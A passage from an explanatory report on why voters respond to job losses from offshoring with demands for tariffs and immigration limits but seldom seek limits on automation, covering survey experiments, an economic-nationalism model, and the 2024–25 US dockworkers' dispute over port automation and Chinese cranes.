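This is good evidence that import competition in a worker's own industry does not explain the hostility, but weaker evidence that the hostility has nothing to do with real losses from trade. Restaurants lose customers when a nearby factory closes, and Acemoglu and colleagues' local estimates of the China shock include these jobs among the losses. The test settles very little about immigration, because people can move to Ohio and wait tables there even though they can't do the job from abroad. A waiter who wants less immigration may therefore be thinking of actual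 competitors.

### What people want when they read about different causes

Rodrik and Di Tella's garment-factory experiment had seven groups of about 800 people each. In the control group, 9 percent wanted the government to limit imports, 70 percent wanted financial help for workers who lose their jobs, and the rest wanted the government to do nothing. The other six groups read that 900 jobs were at risk. The table shows how each cause of the job losses changed the share wanting import limits. The last two columns cover people who supported Clinton or Trump outright and omit those who only leaned one way.

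| What readers learned about the plant | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closure (share wanting import limits) | 9% | 7% | 17% |
| New technology | +5 points | 0 | +8 |
| Falling demand | +6 | +1 | +13 |
| Bad management | +1 | −2 | +5 |
| Move to France | +14 | +7 | +28 |
| Move to Cambodia | +20 | +9 | +39 |
| Move to Cambodia, with a mention of labor abuses there | +20 | +12 | +34 |

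Even among people who read that technology had closed the plant, only about one in seven chose import limits, and most still preferred financial help for the workers. Bad management was the only explanation that clearly raised support for such help, and it barely changed demand for import limits. Rodrik and Di Tella suggest that people did not want to reward the managers with a tariff, which would help the company as well as its employees.

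Reading about a move abroad raised demand for import limits by about 20 points both among people without a college degree and among those with one, but by only about 8 points among people with a postgraduate degree.

For *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) surveyed 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022, using quotas to match the population on sex, age, race, income, education and region. Everyone read a short news article about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its workers. One group was given no reason for the layoffs, and a second learned that machines would replace the workers. A third read the article about machines after a short text saying that the US government ranked among the world's most effective. Respondents then rated six policies, including tariffs and limits on immigration.

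Learning that machines were responsible made almost no difference to the policies people wanted. Ladreit's index of support for tariffs and immigration limits was 0.03 standard deviations lower in the second group than in the first (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to rule out a fall of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. About three-quarters of the first group already favored retraining, and as many favored financial help. Support for these policies did not change either.

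Readers did become more forgiving of the company. The share who thought firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost rose 4 points, from 36 percent. They also became more pessimistic about technology's effect on American jobs, but no more worried about their own. Ladreit concludes that people do not demand action against automation because they find it fair enough and do not expect it to happen to them.

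In three experiments, published in 2022 as *No Rage Against the Machines*, Zhang told participants how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation. According to Ladreit, this corrected their views about the threat to American jobs, so they probably took the information in. But it did not change their preferences on trade, immigration or redistribution, or make them keener on retraining programs.

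In Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*, Zhang suggested that economic anxiety "might not be the main driver" of support for Donald Trump, and that some people may feel threatened by immigrants and foreign workers as groups. Axios' *China blamed for destroying U.S. manufacturing* (2018) reported that Mutz had also found an explanation for the populist vote separate from job destruction.

Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, found that reading about jobs lost to technology made Republicans more likely to want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats more likely to want higher tariffs. People in general remained reluctant to support limits on the technology itself. Ladreit reports that the experiment had an average effect of zero on trade and immigration views, but this average hides the difference between the parties. Ladreit also reports that the texts raised demand for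 limits on how companies use new technology, so that demand probably rose from a low level.

Stories about foreign causes affect people much more. Mutz ran two experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, that varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or to automation. The attribution affected their support for international trade, how bad they felt about the losses, and whether they believed tariffs could bring factory jobs back. White Americans who read about even a single job lost to trade expressed a stronger sense of national superiority.

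Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2023), in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy*, gave people short statements of research findings in survey experiments between 2018 and 2022. A statement linking trade to lost factory jobs consistently raised support for limits on trade. A statement about the jobs that trade creates backfired.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison groups. Rodrik and Di Tella compared a plant that technology had closed with a plant that stayed open, so their 5-point effect combines the reaction to machines with the reaction to 900 people losing their jobs. An article that attributed the closure to falling demand, and mentioned neither machines nor foreigners, raised support for import limits by 6 points. Readers of the technology article were no more protectionist than that group. Ladreit made a similar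 comparison by presenting every group with a layoff, and found no effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that people react to the layoffs and hardly at all to the machines.

In these experiments, blaming a foreign country for job losses greatly increased demand for protection, while blaming machines barely reduced it. In Rodrik and Di Tella's experiment, support for import limits was 15 percentage points higher when the plant moved to Cambodia than when it automated. Ladreit's participants started from a layoff with no explanation, and learning that machines were responsible barely changed their support for tariffs and immigration limits. If this also holds outside surveys, a politician who blames a foreign country for a layoff has an advantage over an economist who attributes it to automation.

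Respondents' choices also depended on the options they were given. Rodrik and Di Tella let people choose only one response, and import limits were the only one aimed at foreigners. That may explain why Trump supporters who read about technology moved toward import limits, while the Republicans in Wu's 2023 experiment moved toward immigration limits. The one-choice rule may also explain why Wu's Democrats moved toward tariffs and Clinton supporters did not, a difference that is harder to reconcile. About eight in ten Clinton supporters chose financial help for workers, so any of them who also wanted a tariff had to leave it out.

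The texts differed too, although this probably matters less. Rodrik and Di Tella's article named a town and quoted an employee on the "devastating consequences" of the closure, while Zhang's participants learned about a risk that might never affect them. People can easily ignore a general risk when they think their own jobs are safe. But Ladreit also used a story about a particular company, where many employees faced unemployment or lower pay, and the part about machines still made no difference.

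### Whether the blame is a mistake

Wu's 2022 study measured which policies people wanted and how automatable their jobs were, and Wu inferred misattributed blame from the relationship between the two. The study did not measure people's beliefs about what causes job losses, and the relationship can be explained in other ways.

People who know that a machine took their job can still want a tariff. Suppose a packing machine replaces a warehouse worker. The worker may think that a tariff would bring a factory to town, or that lower immigration would reduce competition for the remaining jobs. The tariff might bring no factory and raise the price of everything the worker buys, but then the worker would be wrong about what tariffs do, not about what caused the job loss. An economist could not change the worker's mind by explaining that a machine took the job, because the worker already knows that.

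At least some people seem to reason this way, including the respondents in Rodrik and Di Tella's survey who chose import limits just after reading that technology was closing the plant. Wu's later explanation fits this reading better than the earlier explanation does. In the 2023 paper, Wu argues that people choose policies against foreigners as substitutes for limits on technology because they think those policies could improve wages and job prospects. Wu also describes them as blaming and penalizing groups they dislike, so the two explanations overlap. But people can choose a substitute policy without being wrong about what caused the job losses.

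Ladreit has the most direct evidence on people who say machines hurt them. After reading the news article, respondents reported whether they had ever lost a job to a robot or to a foreign worker. Among those who had read about an unexplained layoff, people who said a robot had displaced them supported immigration limits 0.42 standard deviations more than others, and tariffs 0.27 more. Among those who had read that machines caused the layoff, the gaps were only 0.16 and 0.17, and neither was clearly different from zero. Ladreit concludes that misperceptions about the cause partly drive support for such policies.

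That conclusion is too strong. These respondents had told Ladreit that a robot took their job, so at least about their own case they were blaming the machine. If they still wanted less immigration, they more likely saw it as a remedy, or had become warier of competition in general after losing a job. The drop from 0.42 to 0.16 may also be chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error and researchers usually look for about twice. People who said that a foreign worker had displaced them wanted immigration limits about as much after reading about the machines (a gap of 0.26) as without any explanation (0.25).

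Ladreit's main result is a better test of misattribution. If people who read about an unexplained layoff had assumed that foreigners were behind it, learning that machines were responsible should have reduced their support for tariffs and immigration limits. Their support barely changed. Either few of them had assumed a foreign cause, or the policies they wanted did not depend on what they thought the cause was. Either possibility weakens the claim that people demand protection because they are wrong about why jobs were lost.

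The best evidence on the other side is Mutz's, because it shows that beliefs about causes can matter. People who attribute a job loss to trade are more likely to think that tariffs can reverse it. So when politicians persuade people that trade took jobs that machines actually took, support for tariffs will probably grow. How often that happens depends on the jobs. Blaming trade was largely correct for toy and clothing factories after 2000, for example.

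Neither Gallup nor Wu could compare blame with actual causes for the same people, because Gallup asked about causes without knowing what had happened to its respondents' jobs, and Wu knew how automatable people's jobs were but did not ask about blame. Guisinger and Brutger designed an experiment about General Motors plant closures that comes closer, because it measures whom people hold responsible as well as which policies they want. They argue that the reasons journalists give for a closure, such as foreign competition or costly government policies, change whom the public blames.

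People may also simply mind some causes of job loss more than others. In Magistro and colleagues' conjoint experiment, respondents in the United States and Canada favored generative AI over offshoring. Democrats had the strongest preference, while Republicans and Canadians were more divided. This preference need not come from a factual error. Someone can know that a chatbot and a call center abroad would each eliminate the same 100 jobs and still object more to the call center. That objection is a judgment about whom a country has obligations to, so correcting the facts would not change it.

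Respondents were at least as sensitive to price changes as to job losses in every scenario that Magistro and colleagues tested. Rodrik and Di Tella did not tell respondents that import limits might make clothes more expensive, so their experiment may overstate how much trade protection people would accept if it meant paying higher prices.

Opinion about AI may not have settled yet. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue. Respondents knew little about AI and automation, were widely pessimistic about their effect on jobs, and wanted governments to act. People who are worried and poorly informed may be open to whichever explanation for job losses they hear first, including one that blames foreign rivals.

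It is still unclear why people who know that automation led a plant to close so seldom ask for limits on automation. Dislike of foreigners, affection for technology, and the fact that American companies sell much of the technology may all contribute. An experiment about an auto plant was designed to separate these explanations.

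## The auto plant experiment: why voters restrict imports but spare domestic technology

By April 2020, Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation," "robot" or "technology" in 29. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) report these counts in *Why Populists Neglect Automation* and try to explain the gap. Their explanation does not require voters to be mistaken. They argue that many Americans care where goods come from as well as how much everyone earns. Such a voter will support a tariff on foreign cars but hesitate to restrict machines in which the United States leads the world, even knowing that the machines closed the plant.

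They call this attitude economic nationalism, a preference for domestic production that goes beyond its effect on incomes. Economic nationalists think a self-sufficient country is safer from foreign political pressure. They don't necessarily favor tariffs in general, and may want the government to leave an American industry alone if it sells a lot abroad.

Chaudoin and Mangini also want to explain why voters hurt by trade ask for tariffs instead of transfers. Unemployment benefits or retraining would help a laid-off worker whether the job went to a robot, to Mexico or to Tennessee, yet the public reacts to these losses very differently. The economist Adam Posen, whom they quote, estimated that for each factory job lost to Chinese competition, about 150 were lost to similar shocks in other industries, and that those losses drew less than a hundredth of the public mourning.

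Their explanation requires only that job losses from automation and trade hurt workers about equally but lead voters to want different policies. It doesn't depend on their starting view that automation has displaced far more people than trade has, which is doubtful for American factories between 1990 and 2007.

### A model of tariffs, limits on machines and transfers

The model describes an economic change, such as offshoring or a new machine, that makes the country richer but harms some of its people. Everyone starts with an income of I. The change adds A to total income, but the winners gain more than A and the losers lose the difference. A number called alpha sets how uneven the split is. When alpha is 1.25, the winners gain 125 percent of A and the losers lose 25 percent of it.

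The government can respond in two ways. It can limit the change itself, with a tariff against offshoring or a rule that makes it harder to replace workers with machines. Chaudoin and Mangini call the strictness of this limit p. A stricter limit shrinks A, so the losers lose less and the winners gain less. The government can also let the change happen and take an amount t from the winners to give to the losers. Some of the money goes to waste on the way, so the losers receive a smaller amount, l(t). The two incomes are then:

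winners' income = I + alpha × A(p) − t

losers' income = I + (1 − alpha) × A(p) + l(t)

Chaudoin and Mangini illustrate this with I = 10, alpha = 1.25, A(p) = 10 − p² and l(t) = log(t + 1), where log is the natural logarithm. If the government does nothing, A is 10, so the winners have 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 and the losers have 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

A limit of p = 1 cuts A to 9, which leaves the winners with 21.25 and the losers with 7.75. A transfer of t = 1 leaves A unchanged and gives the winners 21.5 and the losers about 8.19. The transfer is better for both groups, because the winners lose 1 instead of 1.25 and the losers gain 0.69 instead of 0.25.

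But transfers become more wasteful as they grow. Raising the losers' income by one more unit costs the winners t + 1 units through transfers and always 5 units through the limit (1.25 divided by 0.25), so transfers are cheaper until t reaches 4. A voter who cares only about the two incomes, whom Chaudoin and Mangini call a cosmopolitan, would use transfers alone up to that point and add a limit only to help the losers further.

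Economic nationalists also care about the limit for its own sake. They like it when it keeps out imports, and dislike it when it holds back an industry that exports. Chaudoin and Mangini leave the exact formula for a voter's satisfaction open, so a worked example has to assume one. Suppose that a voter scores each outcome by multiplying the winners' income by the cube of the losers' income. This voter wants both groups to do well but cares more about the losers. Suppose also that, for a nationalist, each unit of p adds about 5 percent to the score when it blocks imports and takes off about 5 percent when it restricts American technology. The highest-scoring choices are:

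| Voter and cause of the job losses | Limit (p) | Transfer (t) | Winners' income | Losers' income | Share of redistribution done by transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan, either cause | 1.4 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| Nationalist, jobs move abroad | 2.0 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 41% |
| Nationalist, American machines | 0 | 4.8 | 17.7 | 9.3 | 100% |

All three voters have the same concern for the losers and know exactly what caused the losses. When jobs move abroad, the nationalist wants a stricter limit than the cosmopolitan does, and a smaller transfer because the tariff already protects some of the jobs. When American machines replace the workers, the same nationalist wants no limit and partly makes up for this with a larger transfer.

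The exact numbers depend on the assumed score, but Chaudoin and Mangini show that the tilt toward limits on imports and away from limits on exports holds more generally. They predict the mix of remedies but not the total. A nationalist might want more or less redistribution overall than a cosmopolitan, depending on how wasteful transfers are and how much the limit costs.

The model also assumes that the United States leads in automation technology. That fits software better than the robot arms in a car plant, many of which come from Japanese and European firms. But the theory depends on who voters think makes the machines, and Chaudoin and Mangini could control that in an experiment by telling them.

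### One layoff, four causes

In September and October 2020, the researchers recruited about 6,400 Americans through Lucid, a company that supplies participants for online surveys. They kept the 3,154 who consented and passed two attention checks. Everyone read what looked like a news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The first page was the same for everyone and included a picture of a car worker and a quotation attributed to the chief executive.

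The second page gave the cause, and each participant saw one of four versions at random:

- General Motors was moving the jobs abroad. A photograph showed shipping containers arriving at an American port.
- The company was moving the jobs to other states.
- Robots and software from American firms were replacing the workers. A photograph showed the headquarters of Cisco, a California technology company.
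- Robots and software from firms in Europe and Asia were replacing them. This time the headquarters belonged to Alibaba, a Chinese technology company.

Participants then read a short recap of the cause and rated three proposals for the federal government from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree): raising unemployment benefits, putting higher tariffs on imported cars, and tightening regulations on companies' ability to replace workers with automation. Everyone rated all three, so even people who had read about offshoring gave an opinion on limiting automation, whereas Rodrik and Di Tella's respondents could choose only one remedy.

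The three ratings add up to a measure of overall demand for government action, with a maximum of 300. The total averaged about 180 among people who read that the jobs were going to other states, and was 9.5 points (0.14 standard deviations) higher among those who read that the jobs were going abroad. Neither story about machines changed the total by an amount distinguishable from zero.

To test the model, Chaudoin and Mangini divided each person's rating of a remedy by that person's total. Chaudoin and Mangini's slides from October 2021 give the average shares:

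| Stated cause of the layoffs | Tariffs on cars | Limits on automation | Unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs move abroad | 34.3% | 29.6% | 36.1% |
| Jobs move to other states | 33.3% | 29.3% | 37.4% |
| Machines from American firms | 32.8% | 28.1% | 39.2% |
| Machines from foreign firms | 32.5% | 30.4% | 37.1% |

The share for limits on automation was smallest when American firms had developed the machines and largest when foreign firms had. The difference was about 2.3 percentage points, mostly offset by a 2.1-point fall in the share for unemployment benefits. Both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. The share for car tariffs hardly changed, which makes sense because a tariff on cars does nothing about foreign robots.

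The results for jobs moving abroad are weaker. Compared with people who read about American machines, those who read that the jobs were going abroad gave benefits a share 3.1 points smaller and tariffs a share 1.5 points larger, though the increase for tariffs is barely statistically significant. Compared with a move to another state, a move abroad raises the share for tariffs by only 1.0 point and lowers the share for benefits by 1.3, and neither change is statistically significant. This is the fairest test of whether it matters that the workers taking the jobs are foreign, since both articles describe a relocation. Chaudoin and Mangini suggest that readers saw offshoring as a bigger event and wanted more of every remedy, which could hide a shift from one remedy to another.

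The estimates here come from the August 2021 working paper. An article based on this research appeared in the *Journal of Politics* in 2024 under a new title, *Robots, Foreigners, and Foreign Robots*, and its estimates may differ.

### Small effects and a weak link to nationalism

All these effects are small. A rise of 2.3 points in the share for automation limits equals roughly 4 or 5 points on the 100-point slider, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Support for tariffs was high whatever people read, and even those who learned that American machines had caused the layoffs rated tariffs at nearly 60 out of 100. A candidate probably could not win votes on a difference this size, although a campaign would repeat its message far more often than an experiment does.

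Inattention may explain some of the weakness. At the end of the survey, 97 percent of participants correctly named the industry in the article, but only 63 percent picked the right cause from four options, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. If those who got it wrong had not reacted to the cause at all, the effect among the rest would be about 3.7 points instead of 2.3. The wrong answers also weaken Chaudoin and Mangini's argument that, because the articles stated the cause clearly, ignorance probably can't explain why people reacted differently. More than a third of participants could not identify the cause a few minutes later.

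The attention checks also changed who was in the sample. Lucid recruits people to match the country on age, sex, education, party and income, but about half of those recruited were left out of the final sample. Chaudoin and Mangini found that men were about 14 percentage points less likely than women to pass the checks, and Republicans 6 points less likely than Democrats. The final sample is therefore less representative of the country than the people Lucid recruited.

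A more serious problem is that the most nationalist participants, who should have reacted most, did not. Chaudoin and Mangini measured nationalism with three statements, one of which was that American culture is superior to others. The most nationalist participants gave tariffs a share about 19 points larger than the least nationalist did, and unemployment benefits a share about 19 points smaller. That gap is several times larger than the effect of any article, but it was about the same whichever article people had read. Strong nationalists were not clearly more protective of American machines than other people were, or clearly more willing to limit foreign ones. When the jobs moved abroad instead of to another state, the least nationalist participants changed their mix of remedies more than the most nationalist did.

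The experiment supports the claim that Americans are slightly more willing to limit machines when foreign firms develop them. It is much weaker evidence that a taste for self-sufficiency is the reason, and other reasons are plausible. Chaudoin and Mangini also asked whether the events in the article would make cars worse. People who read about a move abroad agreed more strongly than those who read about a move to another state, by 9.5 points out of 100, so some people in the first group may have wanted a tariff because they expected foreign cars to be worse. Agreement rose by only about 3 points when foreign instead of American firms had developed the machines.

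Among white participants, reading about a move abroad rather than American machines cut the share for unemployment benefits by about 4 points, but it made almost no difference among other participants. Chaudoin and Mangini conclude that their results are not strong evidence that race or hostility to foreigners plays a large role, partly because both groups reacted similarly to foreign machines. Their conclusion seems fair for the machines, but less so for the jobs that moved abroad.

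### Who gets the blame, and what kind of leader people want

Chaudoin and Mangini asked participants what the government should do, not whose fault the layoffs were, so a participant who wanted a tariff might have blamed General Motors, the foreign country or nobody. Guisinger and Brutger did measure responsibility in their own General Motors experiment, and they argue that the reason given in a news report changes whom people blame.

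The two ideas fit together well. A news report may settle what people think happened, and economic nationalism may then affect what they want done about it. But if Guisinger and Brutger are right, politicians and journalists choose the explanation, and their choice matters before any preference for self-sufficiency comes into play. Chaudoin and Mangini agree that elites supply the message, and say their model explains why voters accept some messages more readily than others.

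Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, asked instead what kind of leader people want after a layoff. Between December 2021 and January 2022, just over 3,500 Americans imagined that a company in their area was laying off 1,000 employees. Depending on the group, the company was moving production abroad, replacing people with new technology, or going bankrupt. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that political leaders had a duty to prevent such layoffs.

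Compared with the bankruptcy, the move abroad raised agreement by 1.4 points and the new technology raised it by 0.85. So people expect politicians to do something about automation, though less than about offshoring. This seems to conflict with Chugunova and colleagues' finding that people thought the government less able to do anything about automation than about imports. Both findings could be true if people want politicians to prevent automation but doubt that they can.

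Baccini and colleagues also had participants rate how good five types of politician would be at preventing the layoffs. Two were meant to capture populism: an outsider, and someone who listens to the people. Three were meant to capture authoritarianism: a politician who doesn't feel bound by the rules, one who accepts that change sometimes takes force, and one who helps local people even if it upsets the rest of the country. Ratings of the populist types did not depend on the cause of the layoffs. Ratings of the authoritarian types rose by 0.23 points when the cause was a move abroad. They rose by 0.06 points when the cause was automation, a difference that could easily be chance.

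This is a small change, from an average of about 5.0 to 5.2 on a 10-point scale. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) overstates it, since the participants rated descriptions and did not vote. Many ordinary members of Congress also promise to help local people at the expense of others, so not every item is clearly authoritarian. Still, the effect of offshoring was distinguishable from the effect of automation, even though both scenarios eliminated the same number of jobs in the same place.

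The article does not test why offshoring had this effect. *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, an earlier working paper by Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, proposed that the reason is identity. People consider which groups gain and lose from a change, and offshoring benefits an easily identified group of outsiders, foreign workers, while automation does not. The working paper connects this with beliefs about harm to white workers. In the published experiment, though, race, party and a vote for Trump made little difference to how people responded.

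According to the identity explanation, people mind offshoring because foreigners get the jobs. A robot from Alibaba should then bother them no more than one from Cisco, since neither gives a job to a foreign worker. Economic nationalism predicts that the Alibaba robot will bother them more, because they mind losing production and exports to another country. Chaudoin and Mangini's 2.3-point difference favors economic nationalism, though a broader identity explanation could also account for it by counting the foreign firm's owners and engineers among the outsiders who gain.

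### What the theory predicts about AI

Applied to AI, the model predicts that Americans will be reluctant to limit American systems that replace workers, and will tend to favor compensating the workers instead. It also predicts that they will be more willing to limit foreign systems. This fits Magistro and colleagues' finding that Americans preferred generative AI to offshoring, and Wu's point that Americans like technology despite worrying about jobs.

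Chaudoin and Mangini note that American firms led the development of automation, but that China and others are catching up. If foreign technology becomes the main threat to American jobs, they suggest, economic nationalists may start to support limits on all automation, including the kind that American firms sell. Their survey question allows for this because it asked about any company's ability to replace workers, not just about foreign machines. For the same reason, it can't show whether people who read about Alibaba wanted to restrict all automation or only foreign automation.

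The model predicts that people in a country that does not lead in technology will more readily support regulating it from the start, because such rules would do little harm to the country's standing. It can explain why two countries treat the same technology differently without assuming that anyone is ignorant or prejudiced.

The model also applies to safety regulation. One of Chaudoin and Mangini's examples of a limit on automation is a rule that delays new technology by requiring extensive testing. An economic nationalist would dislike such a rule because it might weaken an industry in which the country leads. Politicians make a similar argument when they warn that AI rules will hand the advantage to China. The claim that the US is in a race with China could therefore reduce support for safety rules even among voters who have never blamed foreigners for job losses.

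This reasoning applies less well to AI safety. In the model, voters give up limits on domestic technology because transfers can largely replace them, and laid-off workers can live on unemployment benefits. Transfers are a much poorer substitute when the harm is an accident or a cyberattack, so voters who would spare American technology when jobs are at stake might still insist on testing it for safety. Neither experiment asked about this, and both took place before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. McGill University lists reactions to job losses from new AI among the topics Baccini's team plans to study next.

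Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, argue that parties have said less about who loses from technology than about who loses from other economic shocks, and that they have a growing incentive to make the issue their own. That would be easier if the machines were foreign. GZERO Media's commentary *When Chinese robots replace service jobs* points out that a robot greeting guests in a hotel lobby is far more visible than software in a distant factory, and that it carries a brand name. If the brand is foreign, people will conclude that "their machine replaced our person." American dockworkers made a similar complaint in 2024, when they fought port automation by attacking the foreign companies that wanted it.

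## The US port dispute of 2024 and 2025: automation blamed on foreign shipping companies

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the American East and Gulf coasts, bargains with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and terminal operators. Many of the shipping lines are foreign. Maritime Professional's *Trump Signals Support for ILA Dockworkers* lists the American operations of Switzerland's Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC), Denmark's Maersk and China's COSCO among the employers.

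In July 2023, more than a year before the strike, the union's president, Harold Daggett, showed an audience a video of driverless vehicles moving containers at a Maersk terminal in Los Angeles. According to the video, automation had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs at terminals in Los Angeles and neighboring Long Beach. Daggett objected to the automated terminal, asking, "Who the hell is a foreign company like Maersk to come to America" (S&P Global, 2023).

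Daggett knew that machines threatened dock jobs and said so. He blamed foreign shipping companies for choosing to buy the machines, so his complaint differed from the misattribution discussed so far.

### The strike and the quarrel over yard cranes

About 45,000 dockworkers walked out on October 1, 2024, closing ports that handle roughly 60 percent of US seaport container traffic. They went back after three days, when employers agreed to raise wages by 62 percent over six years, lifting top hourly pay from $39 to $63. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal depended on the two sides also settling their dispute over automation by January 15.

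During the strike, people mostly used the word "foreign" in arguments about money. In ILA's *Acting U.S. Labor Secretary Julie Su Says Giant Shipping Magnates Should Share* (2024), Daggett demanded a share of the profits of "Foreign Ocean Carriers". Biden (2024) also called the employers "foreign-owned carriers" when he urged them to make a fair offer, and pointed out that some carriers' profits had grown by more than 800 percent since before the pandemic.

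Once the two sides had settled wages, they argued about rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle long rows of containers in the yard and stack them. In the semi-automated version, software controls most of the lifting and carrying, and a worker, often in an office, guides each container through the last few inches. Harold Daggett's son Dennis, the union's executive vice president, said these cranes were really 95 percent automated, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. The employers said the existing contract allowed the cranes.

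Dennis Daggett, in *The ILA's Fight Against Automation*, wrote that the union was not against modernization but could not support technology that threatened jobs and national security. The ILA also suggested that manufacturers could build cranes that stacked containers just as densely while a union operator controlled the whole movement.

Donald Trump, then president-elect, met both Daggetts at his Florida home on December 12 and took their side in a post on his social network. "The amount of money saved is nowhere near the distress, hurt and harm" to American workers, he wrote of automation, according to the text published by the ILA (2024). He complained that foreign companies "have made a fortune in the U.S." and were looking for every last penny. He wanted them to spend their money on "the great men and women on our docks" rather than on machinery. He did not single out China, although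 a Chinese shipping line was among the employers.

The employers replied the same day, saying they shared Trump's goal of protecting and adding American jobs but needed modern technology to achieve it. Fortune (2025) reported that they also argued American ports were falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Like race framing, this argument treats a foreign lead as a reason to lift limits at home, whereas the union had focused on foreign owners.

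### What the contract allows

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on January 8, 2025, and union members approved it in February. Harold Daggett said the agreement gave "full protections against automation." The Maritime Executive, a trade magazine, pointed out that the union had earlier refused to accept even semi-automation, and that other news organizations were describing the deal as a compromise.

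The contract's text, which USMX publishes in full, supports the description of a compromise. Until September 30, 2030, employers may not build fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, which the contract defines as "devoid of human interaction." They also may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, or use "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" for the clerical work of the union's clerks and checkers, who record what arrives and leaves.

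Employers won the right to install more yard cranes and run them remotely. In return, a union operator must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement when the crane serves a ship or a truck, which is close to what the union had suggested. Software may help the operator within the stacks. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, each new crane must have at least one operator of its own.

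An employer who wants any other significant new technology must notify the union in writing and then negotiate staffing with the local branch for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to binding arbitration. If an outside auditor finds that a terminal has broken the rules, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for local workers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labor.

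The previous contract had already banned full automation and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the union's main gain was guaranteed jobs wherever employers bring in partial automation.

### What automation does to dock jobs

The employers' best example was one of their own terminals, which had installed rail-mounted cranes more than a decade earlier. USMX said in *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future of the Maritime* (2024) that the terminal could handle only 775,000 containers with its old equipment and nearly doubled its volume with the new cranes. The number of workers rose from about 600 a day to nearly 1,200.

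If those figures are right, the terminal handled about as many containers per worker as before, so the cranes saved hardly any labor. They did save land by packing containers more tightly, which is a benefit at a port with no room to grow. But the example doesn't show that the cranes created the jobs, because the extra cargo may have come partly from other terminals. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025) notes that changes in trade volume may affect port jobs more than automation does.

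Two 2022 studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach disagree in a similar way. The West Coast employers paid for one, which found that paid hours at the two automated terminals rose by 31.5 percent between the year before automation and 2021, compared with 13.9 percent at the other terminals, according to AJOT, a transport trade journal. The West Coast dockworkers' union paid for the other, which found that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. That is roughly 600 jobs, the same number as in Daggett's video.

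Both findings could be correct. Suppose a terminal with 1,000 workers automates, and its cargo then grows by 60 percent while its workforce grows by 30 percent. With its old equipment, it would have needed 600 more workers to handle the extra cargo, but it hired only 300. If all the extra cargo came from a conventional terminal next door, that terminal would need 600 fewer workers. The port would have a net loss of 300 jobs, even though the automated terminal had been hiring.

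Research has not settled how automation affects port jobs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators, unions and other parties for *Port Infrastructure* (2024). It found too few studies published since 2018 to draw broad conclusions about the effects of automation, and it could not get suitable data. Some interviewees said automation had cut jobs, particularly at terminal gates, while others said they had expanded and needed at least as many workers as before.

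The evidence on productivity is no clearer. Most of the people GAO interviewed thought automation could increase a terminal's capacity. But two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Others said automated cargo-handling machines could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for themselves, by which time they might need replacing. Maersk's terminal company opened North America's first semi-automated terminal in Virginia in 2007, but it did not bring returns initially, according to Fortune (2018).

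The employers were right that American ports were less automated. Nine of the ten foreign ports that GAO examined used automated cargo-handling equipment, compared with four of the ten largest American ports. Union contracts explain only part of the gap. Foreign ports also handle more cargo, which spreads the cost of the machines, and move more of it directly from ship to ship, which is easier to automate.

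### The separate argument about Chinese cranes

While the union and the employers argued about yard cranes, the federal government worried about ship-to-shore cranes. A Coast Guard admiral told reporters in February 2024 that nearly 80 percent of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports came from China and could be controlled, serviced and programmed remotely. Much of the attention fell on ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer. Fortune (2024) reported that Chinese diplomats dismissed the concern.

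*2025CTIME Chinese Cranes Special Edition* (2025), by U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command, describes how hackers could use Chinese-made cranes to spy on ports or disrupt them. ZPMC often assembles and configures its cranes in China from parts made in several countries, and the Chinese government can require state-owned companies to cooperate. Someone could tamper with a crane during that work, leaving it open to hackers later. The report identifies a vulnerability and does not describe an actual attack.

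In February 2024 the Coast Guard ordered the owners and operators of more than 200 Chinese-made cranes to take steps against cyberattacks, according to FreightWaves' *US targets Chinese-made container cranes in spy crackdown*. The Coast Guard issued a second directive that November. The Biden administration also offered money to help the American subsidiary of Mitsui, a Japanese company, build cranes in the United States for the first time in 30 years.

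In 2025, the Trump administration's Office of the US Trade Representative announced a 100 percent duty on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes, starting November 9 (*Notice of Modification and Proposed Modification of Section 301 Action*, 2025). It said the duty would reduce dependence on China, make supply chains more secure and give the United States leverage in negotiations, but it did not give protecting dockworkers' jobs as a reason. The administration suspended the duty the day after it took effect, as part of a trade deal with China.

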